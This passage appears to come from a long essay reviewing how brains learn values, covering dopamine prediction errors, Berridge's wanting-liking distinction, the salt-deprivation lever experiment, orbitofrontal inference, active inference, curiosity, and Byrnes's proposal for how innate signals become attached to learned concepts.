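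Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a dopamine signal in mice that seems to measure how unexpected an action is, regardless of the reward it brings. The mice heard a burst of tones and had to go to one port if the tones were mostly high and to another if they were mostly low. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the part furthest back, rose when the mice moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. This response shrank as the mice got used to making a particular movement after a particular sound, and grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound. Making the reward larger or smaller than usual did not change the response.

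Stimulating dopamine release there gradually made mice more likely to repeat the choice they had just made after that kind of sound. The mice showed no sign of enjoying or disliking the stimulation. In a computer model, a system that learned only from these action errors never mastered the task, because it repeated its early random choices. When Greenstreet and colleagues added a system that learned from reward, the two together learned faster than the reward system alone, with the reward system finding the right action and the other system making it routine.

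These results are compatible with the standard theory, because Greenstreet and colleagues also found signals much like reward prediction errors in the ventral striatum. Different dopamine neurons may well have different functions. But that possibility can't resolve the disagreement with Jeong and colleagues, who also took their measurements in the ventral striatum.

### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, separates two parts of reward that people usually treat as one. *Liking* is the pleasure of getting something. *Wanting* is the pull that a thing, or a cue for it, exerts on someone's attention and behaviour. Researchers measure liking in rats by watching how they react to tastes. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste sugar, and gape when they taste something nasty. Researchers measure wanting by how eagerly rats approach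 things and work for them.

Wanting a reward and liking it can occur separately. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, reviewed earlier experiments and tested animals after depleting their dopamine. They concluded that dopamine makes rewards attractive but doesn't produce the pleasure of a reward or learning about it. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, they trace wanting to large, robust brain systems that include dopamine, and liking to smaller, more fragile systems that don't depend on it. They think addiction greatly strengthens wanting, so a smoker may crave cigarettes more and more while enjoying them no more than before.

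The experiment by Steinberg and colleagues seems to greatly weaken the claim that dopamine doesn't contribute to learning. There is also some evidence against the idea that a burst of dopamine is enough to make an animal want something. Weixing Pan reports that stimulating dopamine neurons at the time of a reward can keep animals seeking it, but that stimulating the neurons in place of a cue doesn't make the animals start seeking it. Both results concern which processes dopamine supports, and neither undermines the distinction between wanting and liking.

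Berridge's theory also gives the body a larger part in wanting. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces this idea to Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that how strongly a learned cue attracts an animal depends on the animal's state at the time. The smell of a bakery attracts a hungry person more than someone who has just had lunch. This could be because people have smelled bakeries in both states and learned a value for each. To rule that out, an experimenter needs to test an animal in a bodily state it has never been in before.

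### The salt experiment

Lack of salt is such a state for laboratory rats, because their food always contains plenty. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used this to find out whether a cue that an animal had learned to avoid could suddenly attract it. (The Robinson here is Mike Robinson; Berridge's co-author on addiction is Terry Robinson.)

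Researchers fitted twelve rats with tubes that delivered liquid straight into their mouths. When one lever slid out of the wall with a particular sound, the rats got a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. When another lever slid out with a different sound, they got sugar water. No liquid followed a third lever. The rats didn't have to do anything to receive the liquids, and they couldn't refuse them.

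The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that made their bodies react as if they were dangerously short of salt. The next day, the researchers presented the levers again, without any liquid.

The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They hadn't yet tasted the salt water in their new state, and it had disgusted them every time before. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever didn't change, and they went on ignoring the lever that predicted nothing, so the drugs hadn't just made them more active or more drawn to levers in general. More than 80% of them also made some of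 the mouth movements that rats make when they like a taste, before any salt had touched their tongues.

The researchers gave the rats the salty water again only after these trials, and this time the rats liked it. Several days later, when their salt levels had returned to normal, the rats were much less attracted to the lever. They hadn't tasted the very salty water since the day they were short of salt, so this change didn't come from new experience with it either.

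A stored value can't explain what happened. Suppose the rats had learned that the salt lever was worth −1. In the formula, that number changes only when the rat meets the lever and finds that the result is better or worse than predicted. The rats had no such experience overnight, so they would have avoided the lever when it next appeared and come to like it gradually, after several pleasant tastes of salt.

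Robinson and Berridge describe the result with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, which adds the logarithm of κ, a number representing the brain's current state, to the learned value. If the state is the same as it was during training, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the lever is still worth −1. If lack of salt raised κ to 20, the natural logarithm would be about 3, and the lever would be worth 2. These figures are only illustrative. The formula doesn't explain why the sugar lever did not become more attractive too, as it should have if κ rose for every cue. The rats must have remembered that the salt lever meant a salty taste.

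Remembering that the lever means a salty taste is more useful to a rat than remembering only that the lever is bad, because the rat can combine the memory of the taste with its innate response to lack of salt. Otherwise, it would have to learn about the lever again when its needs changed. Robinson and Berridge mention reports of Kenyan elephants that had chewed salty rock in a volcanic cave and later followed the smell of the volcano's smoke back to the cave.

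Other evidence makes it less certain that dopamine was responsible. In separate rats, a marker of recent nerve-cell activity rose sharply in the nucleus accumbens and the area that supplies it with dopamine when the rats saw the lever while short of salt. But this only shows that these regions were active. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on rats' appetite for salt. Drinking salt water isn't the same as being drawn to a lever, so both findings could be right.

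### Habits and goals

An animal can also keep doing something after it has stopped wanting the result. Psychologists test for this with *outcome devaluation*. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill. They then give the rat the lever but no food, so it can't learn anything new about the result of pressing. If the rat presses less than before, its action was goal-directed, because it depended on how much the rat wanted the food. If it presses just as much, it is acting from habit.

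The action errors that Greenstreet and colleagues found could explain how habits form. These errors strengthen whatever an animal repeatedly does in a given situation, regardless of the result. Someone who has changed jobs may set off for the old office one morning without wanting to go there, and a smoker may light a cigarette without wanting one.

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine argue that goal-directed action is limited because animals often have to discover how good something is in a particular bodily state before they will work for it in that state. They call this *incentive learning*. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which rats that were short of salt didn't do what had previously earned them salt until they had tasted salt in their new state and found it good.

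Lack of salt made a lever attractive to rats at once in one experiment, but in others it didn't make them act to get salt. Robinson and Berridge suggest that a distinctive cue, such as a lever that suddenly appears, explains the difference. They also cite a study in which rats short of salt did press more on a lever that had been paired with salt, perhaps because the lever was a cue as well as a tool. If people work similarly, someone may feel drawn to a thing before they have considered whether it is worth having.

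### Whether a want can outlive its reward

In the 1930s the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that adult motives can become independent of the needs they grew out of. He called this *functional autonomy*. A sailor may first go to sea to earn a living, but still long for the sea years after retiring with plenty of money.

The retired sailor's longing for the sea could last for decades without contradicting the prediction-error formula. The brain lowers a cue's value only when the animal meets the cue and no reward follows. If the tone keeps sounding but the juice stops coming, the tone's value falls from 0.875 to 0.44, then 0.22, then 0.11, and the light loses its value soon afterwards. The sailor never goes back to sea, so he has no chance to learn that it no longer brings him anything.

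Even when animals do have that chance, they don't forget everything they learned. In another test, Jeong and colleagues stopped giving mice sugar after the sound. The mice soon stopped licking in anticipation, but the sound kept triggering dopamine release long afterwards. The causal theory predicts this, because the absence of sugar gives the mice no new information about what used to come before sugar.

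The dopamine response to the sound faded faster when the mice also got sugar at other times, even though sugar still followed every sound, than when the sound was played without sugar. If the same is true of people, a man who loves a pub because he meets his friends there would lose his attachment sooner if he also saw them elsewhere than if he drank at the pub alone. Nobody has tested this on attachments of that kind, and a dopamine response in a mouse that has stopped licking is a weak sort of want.

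Habits can last even longer. Greenstreet and colleagues cite evidence that links between sights and actions in the primate counterpart of the tail of the striatum survive for more than 100 days without reward. But a person can have a habit without wanting anything, so habit would better explain why a retired sailor still wakes at four for his watch than why he misses the sea.

Allport's examples are hard to test because the original reward is rarely the only one. Besides his wages, the sailor had company, skill and the respect of his crew, and remembering them may still be pleasant. If those rewards sustain his longing, the longing has a new source but still depends on reward. Addiction may come closer to what Allport had in mind, since on Berridge's theory someone can go on wanting a drug they no longer enjoy. But the drug has changed the system that produces wanting, which going to sea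 presumably doesn't do.

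## What the predicting cortex contributes

The retired sailor can long for the sea only because he can think of it while on land. Reward learning can make the idea of the sea attractive, but the brain has to form that idea first. The cortex seems to do most of this, and it learns how the world works by predicting the next sensory input.

### From prediction to concepts

*Predictive processing* is a family of theories about this learning. As *Repeating patterns* describes it, higher areas of the cortex predict the activity of lower areas, which are closer to the senses. Each lower area compares the prediction with its input and sends back only what the prediction missed. The higher areas use this error to adjust their model and make the next prediction a little better. The error has nothing to do with reward. For example, a wrong note in a familiar tune produces an error even in a listener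 who doesn't care about the tune.

This kind of learning needs no teacher, because the next moment always shows whether the prediction was right. It also favours ideas that predict many things at once. A girl may notice that the same few classmates share their lunch with her, save her a seat and ask where she was after she has been ill. If she thinks of them as her friends, she can predict all of this and more. The idea of a nation helps someone predict which language strangers will speak and which football results will upset them. An idea of one's own future connects this month's savings with old age decades away. Language and other people supply much of the content of these concepts, but the concepts would be useful even to a system that only made predictions.

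A cortex that only made predictions would have no reason to prefer one outcome to another. A con artist who doesn't value trust still needs to understand it at least as well as a loyal friend does. Predictive learning can explain how a person is able to care about friendship, but not, by itself, why they would rather have friends than be alone.

### Working out the value of something new

A model of the world lets people work out what something is worth before they try it. *Interactions between human orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus support model-based inference* (Wang, Schoenbaum and Kahnt, 2020) gives the example of a new restaurant with the same chef as an old favourite. A diner can expect to enjoy the new restaurant by combining what they know about the chef with their memory of the old restaurant's food.

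Researchers study this ability in rats with a procedure called *sensory preconditioning*. They first present hungry rats with pairs of neutral cues: A before B, and C before D. Later, they pair B with food and present D without it. Finally, they present A and C alone, without food. Normal rats go to the food port more during A than during C, although neither cue has been paired with food.

The prediction-error formula doesn't explain this. Unlike the tone, whose value transferred to the light, B had no value when it followed A, so the error was 0 + 0 − 0 and A's stored value stayed at zero. When B later became valuable, A was no longer being presented, so its value couldn't be updated. The rats seem to have remembered that A leads to B and combined this with what they later learned about B.

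Jones, Esber and colleagues (2012), in *Orbitofrontal cortex supports behavior and learning using inferred but not cached values*, tested whether this depends on the orbitofrontal cortex, the region just above the eyes. According to *Orbitofrontal neurons signal sensory associations underlying model-based inference*, when they inactivated it during the final test, the rats lost their extra interest in A but still responded normally to B. The rats could still use a value stored from experience, but they couldn't infer a new one. Jones and colleagues concluded that the region gives access to a model of the world from which the brain can compute value, rather than simply signaling how much things are worth.

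Costa and colleagues found the same pattern when they silenced the region in eight rats and compared them with six controls. Groups that small can't settle much on their own, but they also measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens. This release reflected the inferred value of A, and silencing the orbitofrontal cortex disrupted that effect. A value that the cortex infers can therefore influence the same dopamine system that responds to food.

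The orbitofrontal cortex also seems to help build the model. Hart, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex*, silenced it in 21 rats only while they were exposed to the meaningless pairs. It worked normally afterwards, and these rats learned to associate B with food as well as the 22 controls did. In the final test, the controls responded more to A than to C, by a margin that only just reached statistical significance, but the silenced rats did not. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that the silencing might have reduced the rats' attention to the cues. They also point out that this sort of learning needs the hippocampus and several other cortical areas.

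Hart and colleagues then gave some of the control rats an injection that made them ill after eating the sugar pellets. When these rats next heard or saw A, they went to the food port much less than rats made ill a day after eating the pellets. Their interest in A therefore depended on their still wanting the pellets. If A had acquired a stored value of its own, the rats should have kept some of that interest.

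How the orbitofrontal cortex does this is less clear. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* reports that silencing the region in nine rats while they were learning the result of a choice made their next choice less consistent with planning. Silencing it while they were choosing had no such effect. This is hard to reconcile with the finding of Jones and colleagues, whose rats needed the region during the test. The tasks may explain the difference, since the nine rats made the same kind of decision over hundreds of sessions, whereas Jones and colleagues gave their rats a problem they had never faced.

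People can make the same inference. Wang and colleagues showed 24 volunteers pairs of pictures, then taught them that the second picture earned a dollar in some pairs and nothing in others. When the volunteers then predicted which of the first pictures would earn money, they were right more often than not. They answered more slowly about these than about pictures they had seen rewarded, and those who remembered the pairs best made the best predictions. As the volunteers learned the pairs, patterns of activity for paired pictures grew more alike in the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus. In the final test, the researchers could read the expected reward from activity in the orbitofrontal cortex but not reliably from the hippocampus. The two regions also became more closely coordinated when the volunteers had to infer the reward.

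This helps explain how people can want things far beyond their experience. A teenager can want to become a surgeon without having held a scalpel, because she can connect the job with things she already values, such as being useful or having her parents' respect. But every chain of inference in these experiments ended in food or money. The rats' cortex let them infer that A was worth approaching because B led to sugar, but they wanted sugar for reasons that had little to do with inference.

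### Personal values in the scanner

Only a few brain-imaging studies have looked directly at personal values, such as benevolence or tradition, rather than at rewards like sugar and money. Chuang, Su and Goh (2020), in *Neural responses reveal associations between personal values and value-based decisions*, measured how highly 43 young adults in Taiwan rated two of Schwartz's values, hedonism and security. The volunteers accepted or rejected 225 bets in a scanner. One bet offered a 71% chance of winning 48 points and a 29% chance of losing 48, an average gain of about 20 points.

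Volunteers who rated security highly turned down more bets. Those who rated hedonism highly accepted more of the bets they would probably lose, mainly when the stakes were small, but didn't accept more bets overall. Both effects only just reached statistical significance. Among the 40 volunteers with usable scans, those who rated hedonism higher also showed stronger responses to likely losses when the stakes were high, in parts of the prefrontal cortex and in the caudate, which is part of the striatum. The caudate result disappears under a stricter statistical threshold.

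Chuang and colleagues speculate that the prefrontal activity reflects an effort at self-control when a hedonistic person faces a tempting but bad bet. The behaviour doesn't fit that explanation very well. The brain responses were strongest for large bets that people would probably lose, but the hedonistic volunteers were more willing to accept small ones.

Xie, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *The neural correlates of value hierarchies*, scanned a much larger sample of 610 Chinese students as they lay at rest. They expected people with different value priorities to differ in the prefrontal cortex, the cingulate cortex and the insula, a fold of cortex that processes sensations from inside the body. Spontaneous activity differed only in the insula. The strongest correlation they report between a group of values and any brain measure is 0.14, so the measure accounts for about 2% of the differences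 between people in those values. They call the analysis exploratory.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show what causes what. People whose brains react strongly to the threat of loss may come to value security, or people raised to value security may learn to watch for losses. Growing up with little money could cause both. Chuang and colleagues claim only an association, and neither team followed people over time. Finding a trace of a value in the cortex also wouldn't show that the value began there, since anything people learn must change their brains somewhere.

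### Preferences as predictions

Some theorists give prediction a much larger role. In *active inference*, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, wanting something is a kind of prediction. Suppose a woman's brain predicts that she will be warm, but signals from her skin indicate that she is cold. She can reduce the error through perception, by revising the prediction and accepting that she is cold, or through action, by putting on a coat to make the prediction come true. On this view, her preference for warmth is a prediction that she doesn't give up easily.

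To choose between actions, the brain estimates a quantity called *expected free energy* for each one and picks the action with the lowest:

expected free energy = expected surprise − expected information gain

The preference term is the surprise of an outcome, which is the negative logarithm of its probability under the person's preferences. Preferred outcomes are therefore unsurprising, and disliked ones are very surprising. The information term measures how much an action should reduce the person's uncertainty about the world. It has a minus sign, so an action scores better if the person should learn more from it.

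A hungry visitor to a strange town might have preferences that give a probability of 0.9 to getting lunch and 0.1 to going without. Surprise is the negative natural logarithm of these probabilities, so it is about 0.11 for lunch and 2.30 for no lunch. The visitor knows that the canteen runs out of food on three days in ten, so another visit would teach them nothing new about it. A nearby café either always serves lunch or never does, and the visitor thinks the two are equally likely.

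| Place | Expected surprise | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canteen | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Café | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

The visitor tries the café, even though the canteen is more likely to provide lunch, because one visit will settle whether the café serves it. After that there is nothing more to learn, so the next day's choice depends only on the preference term. If the café is closed, its score rises to 2.30 and the visitor goes to the canteen.

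The best-known objection to theories of this kind is the *dark-room problem*. If organisms try to avoid surprise, they should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing surprising would happen. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who says that the limited appeal of this choice shows that perception and action must involve more than reducing surprise.

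Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in 2012 that the objection rests on a misunderstanding of the word "surprise". An outcome is surprising only relative to some model, and the human model doesn't predict long stays in dark rooms. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* remarks that a bat, by contrast, might be at home in one. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* also argues that surprise is relative to a model, and adds that some of the predictions that define it can be innate. For example, natural selection may have given animals an aversion to dehydration, which in this theory means a standing prediction that they will have enough water. A person who stayed in the dark room would soon be thirsty, which would be very surprising given that prediction.

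The reply works, but it makes the theory depend heavily on which predictions an animal starts with. Whether people like dark rooms or not, a theorist can say that their model predicts what they prefer. As with set points, a theorist can always add another prediction to fit the behaviour. The philosopher Colin Klein argues in *What do predictive coders want?* that the dark-room problem is serious for this sort of theory, because the solutions based on predictive coding either fail to fit the evidence or need more computation than is feasible. He thinks Friston's broader principle might escape the problem, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false.

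A related objection is that predictions of this kind are just desires under another name, and that they work poorly as desires. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, start from the ordinary view that a rat presses a lever because it believes food will come and wants the food. In active inference, a single prediction is meant to serve as both belief and desire. If the brain gives more weight to the senses, the prediction changes to match them and works like a belief. If it gives more weight to the prediction, the body moves to fulfil it and the prediction works like a desire.

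A student who expects to fail an exam and badly wants to pass seems to need a strong belief and a strong desire with opposite contents at the same time. But giving more weight to one means giving less to the other, as *Active inference and speech motor control* explains in restating the argument by Yon and colleagues. The same problem comes up when someone reaches for a cup, because they need to track where their hand is while aiming for where it should end up.

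Andy Clark, who co-wrote the 2012 reply, defends the single-prediction view in *Beyond desire* (2020). He holds that desires are webs of prior "beliefs", some of which are placed to bring about action. A web can hold more than one prediction, so the student might predict that she will fail this particular paper while also predicting, at a more general level, that she is someone who gets through her exams. In *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (2024), Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld develop a similar idea, in which the brain gives priority to certain predictions that they call "first priors".

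Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) think the two sides are partly talking about different theories. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* distinguishes a version that reduces desires to beliefs from one that includes preferences as something extra. The second version is much closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. The formula for expected free energy looks like the second version, since the visitor's preference for lunch is a separate part that no amount of learning about cafés would supply.

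If natural selection gave animals an aversion to dehydration that makes them drink, that aversion is an innate drive, whether or not we also call it a prediction. Clark's view would matter more for learned values. A man who thinks of himself as honest may return a lost wallet partly because keeping it would clash with what he expects of himself. That seems plausible, but a theorist of reward learning could say that he enjoys living up to his self-image, and we can't tell from these arguments which explanation is right.

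### Curiosity

Predictive learning doesn't have to produce curiosity, although the information term in active inference makes curiosity look like its natural product. Curiosity affects what a person chooses to do next, and a brain can correct its model after something unexpected happens without seeking out more errors. Someone who only wanted fewer errors might even avoid anything new.

People will make a physical effort to get information they can't use. Goh, Bennett and colleagues (2021), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the subjective value of information*, had 26 volunteers play a lottery with nine red or black cards. The volunteers won 10 cents if most of the cards were the winning colour. They saw some of the cards and could then squeeze a handgrip, sometimes hard, to see the rest. They knew this couldn't change the result and they would learn it at the end of the round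 anyway.

Volunteers squeezed to see the result most often when it was most uncertain, and less often when squeezing took more effort. They were also keener to look when they were likely to win, so they seem to have wanted good news as well as knowledge. Activity in part of the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, tracked how much the information was worth to each volunteer, both when they were deciding and when the answer arrived. This is good evidence that the cortex represents the value of information, but a scan can't show whether the wish to know starts there.

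Experiments on animals suggest that circuits below the cortex also contribute to interest in new things. In 2021, Mehran Ahmadlou and colleagues reported on a group of neurons in the zona incerta, a thin strip of tissue beneath the thalamus. Activating these neurons made mice spend more time investigating unfamiliar objects and other mice, and silencing them made mice spend less. The neurons receive signals from the prefrontal cortex. Ilya Monosov's laboratory found that the zona incerta in monkeys became active when they expected to see a new object. Temporarily disabling the region made the monkeys less inclined to look for new things.

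The cortex is probably needed to recognise that something is new, since that depends on knowing what is old. The zona incerta seems to help turn this recognition into a search. Dopamine may also contribute. When Costa and colleagues suddenly reversed the order of two familiar, meaningless cues, the cue that now came without warning again set off a strong dopamine response, even though no food was involved.

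Some human curiosity may also be learned. A person who has often found that knowing more helps could start to seek information out of habit, and might keep doing so in a lottery where the information is useless. This explanation fits infants less well, because they explore before they have had much chance to learn that exploring helps.

### Preferences that follow choices

People also seem to adjust their preferences to match their past choices, which can look like the cortex revising its model of the self. In a 1956 experiment, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances and then choose between two of them. When the women rated the appliances again, they tended to rate the one they had chosen higher than before and the one they had rejected lower. For decades, psychologists took results like this as evidence that choosing changes what people want.

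In 2010, the economist Keith Chen and the psychologist Jane Risen showed that the same result can appear when nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman would on average rate a toaster 6 out of 8 and a lamp 4, but her ratings vary from day to day, and today she gives both a 5. Offered a choice, she will probably take the toaster, because she likes it more. Her next ratings will probably be closer to 6 and 4. The gap has grown from 0 to 2, but only because the choice revealed a preference that didn't show in her first ratings. Chen and Risen also had people rate things twice before choosing. The gap between the items they later chose and those they rejected still grew from the first rating to the second, when the choice couldn't yet have had any influence.

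Later experiments tried to separate changes in preference from preferences people already had. Tali Sharot and colleagues had volunteers choose between holiday destinations "blind", so that the choice couldn't reveal anything about what they already liked. Afterwards, the volunteers still gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen, but not when a computer had made the choice for them. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman pooled experiments designed to avoid confusing existing preferences with changed ones, and still found a moderate effect. So choices seem to change preferences, though by less than the older experiments suggested.

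The cortex helps bring people's preferences into line with their choices. Keise Izuma and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the posterior medial frontal cortex, near the top of the brain's inner surface, and found that people's preferences then shifted less after a choice. But people might care about consistency because contradicting themselves feels bad, or because others trust them less when they do. In either case, the cortex would detect the mismatch, but the motive to remove it could come from elsewhere. The effect is also small. It can move a holiday destination up a list of places that someone already quite liked, but nobody has shown that it can make a person value something they had no other reason to want.

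## How innate signals become attached to learned concepts

Many people fear death without having experienced it. Evolution may have built in this fear, but genes can't specify in advance which nerve cells will represent death, because the cortex forms that concept during a person's life. The same is true of "my friend" or "an insult". For innate drives to affect how people feel about such things, circuits present at birth must somehow respond to concepts that form years later. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*.

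### Whether genes can reach a concept

Alex Turner, who developed his view in discussions with Quintin Pope, argued in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes can't directly connect innate signals to learned concepts. He came to the question from AI safety, where researchers have similar trouble finding a concept such as "tree" inside a trained network. Turner thinks the cortex probably starts out random, so each person's concepts end up in different cells. If so, genes can't build a circuit that fires when, and only when, someone thinks about a particular concept, such as death, family, cheating on a partner or another person's higher status. Genes still influence these concepts indirectly, because they determine how the cortex learns.

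Turner makes an exception for the senses. Nerve fibres from the eye start in predictable places, so genes could connect them to a crude detector for cute faces, which could then trigger reward.

Genes could specify where to find a concept in the brain if it ended up in roughly the same place in everyone. Turner objects that the cortex of someone blind from birth has a very different layout. A circuit that detected thoughts about people by their usual location would miss them in blind people, who still care about others. His subjective estimate of the chance that genes directly reach several interesting kinds of thought was 4%, then 8% after a conversation, and later 3%. The argument became part of "shard theory", a broader account of how values form that *The heritability of human values* credits mainly to Pope and Turner.

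Jan Kulveit, another researcher, objected that evolution had an easier way to attach innate signals to learned concepts. Animals were finding food, avoiding danger and seeking mates long before they had large learning brains. Evolution only had to connect the newer learning areas to the older circuits that already regulated the body. The cortex receives the effects of those circuits as sensations from inside the body, such as a racing heart, and learns to predict them. A woman who notices a man with a knife feels her body react, so her concept of a dangerous man is tied to that reaction from the start.

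A review published below Turner's essay makes the same objection and concludes that genes can reach many of the concepts that matter for survival. Turner replied that he expected some of this to happen but knew of no evidence that it extends to abstract concepts.

Turner denies that genes contain a detector for thoughts of death, but Kulveit's account doesn't need one, so they disagree less than it might seem. The remaining dispute is over how much bodily signals can single out. Hunger points fairly clearly to food, but it is hard to think of a bodily signal that points to a friend, let alone to fairness.

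### Chicks, babies and faces

Biologists have studied one case in detail, called *filial imprinting*, in which a newly hatched chick soon learns to recognise its mother and follow her. The chick's genes can't specify what that particular hen looks like. In 1991, John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed that an innate process makes the young animal turn towards anything that roughly resembles its own kind, and that the animal then learns what the individual looks like through a second process.

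Johnson and Gabriel Horn found that chicks raised in darkness came to prefer a stuffed hen to other objects. They were also attracted to a stuffed hen with its parts jumbled, if the head and neck were intact. Damage to one region of the forebrain stopped chicks from learning to recognise a particular object, but they were still attracted to hens in general. This learning and the general attraction to hens therefore seem to depend on different parts of the brain.

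Movement attracts chicks too. In 2005, Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues showed newly hatched chicks a few moving points of light. The chicks preferred points that moved like a walking hen to points that moved at random, but they approached points that moved like a walking cat as readily as the hen-like ones. This crude preference works because the animal moving near a new chick is nearly always its mother.

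Byrnes sketches how imprinting might work in geese. A simple detector in the midbrain fires when something mother-like is in view. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, the detector trains a second circuit to respond to whatever the gosling is looking at. Training then stops, so a gosling that imprinted on a boot during that period keeps following boots. Byrnes says he hasn't read enough research to know whether this is correct. Chicks are more flexible than this account suggests. Their learning period lasts longer if they stay in the dark, and a later object can partly replace the first.

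Human babies show something similar. In 1975, Goren, Sarty and Wu moved patterns slowly past babies who were minutes old. The babies turned their heads and eyes further to follow a face-like pattern than a scrambled one. Johnson, Morton and colleagues found the same in 1991, and that the tendency fades at four to six weeks. They suggested that a circuit below the cortex directs newborns to faces until the cortex has learned enough to take over.

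Other researchers doubt that newborns have anything as specific as a face detector. Francesca Simion and her colleagues found that newborns prefer patterns with more elements in the top half, whether or not the pattern looks like a face. The newborns showed no preference for a photograph of a normal face over one with the features rearranged but still mostly near the top. Newborns have also usually seen a few faces before anyone tests them.

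Experiments that controlled what young monkeys saw gave conflicting results. Yoichi Sugita raised monkeys for at least six months without letting them see a face, and they still preferred pictures of faces to pictures of objects. Arcaro, Livingstone and colleagues also raised three monkeys without letting them see faces. These monkeys looked at hands more than faces and never developed the patches of cortex that normally specialise in faces. Both groups were small. A bias toward faces could exist at birth and still need experience to develop further.

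Whether newborns look for faces or just for top-heavy patterns matters little for how innate signals reach learned concepts, because either bias will usually lead a baby to look at the people caring for it. Leopold and Averbeck (2021), in *Self-tuition as an essential design feature of the brain*, think that much of brain development works this way, with innate drives and biases leading a young animal into the experiences that train the rest of its brain. They compare the hypothalamus to a tutor and the telencephalon, which includes the cortex and striatum, to a student. In the simplest version, the hypothalamus wouldn't need a direct connection to the cortex, because a baby that keeps looking at faces learns about them anyway.

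That explains how babies become experts on faces, but people also care about the individuals they recognise. So the learned concept must somehow affect the innate circuits.

### Predictors that learn from innate signals

Byrnes proposes a general way for this to happen in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which he revised as a 2026 preprint. Suppose a neighbour's dog, Rex, bites a girl as she walks past his gate. The pain triggers an innate alarm in her brainstem, which makes her heart race and her muscles tense. According to Byrnes, a small group of cells, probably in or near the amygdala, learns to predict this alarm. These cells receive signals from across the cortex about whatever the girl is perceiving or thinking, and they send their prediction down to the brainstem. They also receive the alarm itself, which shows whether the prediction was right.

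Suppose the predicted alarm is the sum of the links from all the concepts active at that moment. After each event, every active link changes by half of the error, which is the actual alarm minus the predicted alarm. Suppose also that only two concepts matter, Rex and the gate, and that both links start at 0. The numbers are invented.

| Event | Predicted alarm | Actual alarm | Rex link afterwards | Gate link afterwards |
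|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rex bites her at the gate | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| She passes the gate, no Rex | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| She passes the gate again, no Rex | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Rex lunges at her at the gate | 0.63 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

If this continues, the link from Rex will approach 1 and the link from the gate will approach 0. The cells strengthen their links from whatever is active when the alarm sounds and weaken the links that prove misleading, so the process works without any information about which part of the cortex represents Rex.

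A week later, a friend phones the girl to say that Rex has got out. She can't see a dog, but the words activate her concept of Rex, the predictor fires, and her heart starts to race. Her genes specified only the alarm, the cells that learn to predict it and the connection back to the brainstem. Turner's argument doesn't rule this out, because the mechanism works wherever in the cortex her concept of Rex is.

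The method resembles the reward learning through which a tone that preceded juice gained value. But reward learning produces one general estimate of how good things are, whereas Byrnes thinks there are many predictors, each learning from a different innate signal.

The scheme needs at least two additions. Byrnes thinks the brainstem often acts on the predictor's output, so that a predicted alarm causes a real one. On its own, this would make every fear permanent, since being afraid at the gate would seem to confirm that the gate was dangerous. In the table, the alarm is 0 when Rex is absent. This requires other brainstem circuits to cancel the alarm when time passes and nothing bad happens, as Byrnes suggests they do when a child gradually relaxes around a friendly stranger.

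The girl might also have been daydreaming about a birthday party when Rex barked. Byrnes suggests that she doesn't become afraid of parties because the brainstem forces her attention onto the dog before the predictor learns anything. He also thinks the predictor learns little or nothing while she is only imagining or remembering things.

Experiments on fear support the general idea. Rats that get a shock after a tone soon freeze when they hear the tone, and this learning depends heavily on the amygdala. People can learn such a link from words alone. In 2001, Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues told volunteers that they might get a shock when they saw a certain coloured square. The square made them sweat slightly more and activated the left amygdala, although nobody received a shock. So a concept someone has just learned from a sentence can set off a bodily reaction. This fits Byrnes's theory,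 but also fits a theory in which the cortex works out that there is danger and triggers the reaction itself.

On either theory, people can fear death without an innate detector for it. A child may connect death with pain, being unable to breathe, or losing a grandmother, all of which could have set off innate reactions. An adult can also reason that death would end everything else they care about.

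### Sympathy and approval

Social motives are harder to explain, because they often depend on what someone else feels. A woman who watches her brother burn his hand has no burn of her own for a predictor to learn from. Byrnes thinks her brain uses predictors that learned from her own past pain.

He starts from innate detectors for human faces, voices and ways of moving, which trigger a signal that another person is present. Predictors learn from that signal, so it can also fire when she thinks of her brother. For a fraction of a second, the signal turns her attention away from her own bodily sensations. The part of her cortex that represents feelings then settles on whatever feeling fits her brother, in this case pain. A predictor that learned from her own displeasure responds. Because the other-person signal is on at the same time, innate circuits can treat the displeasure as his.

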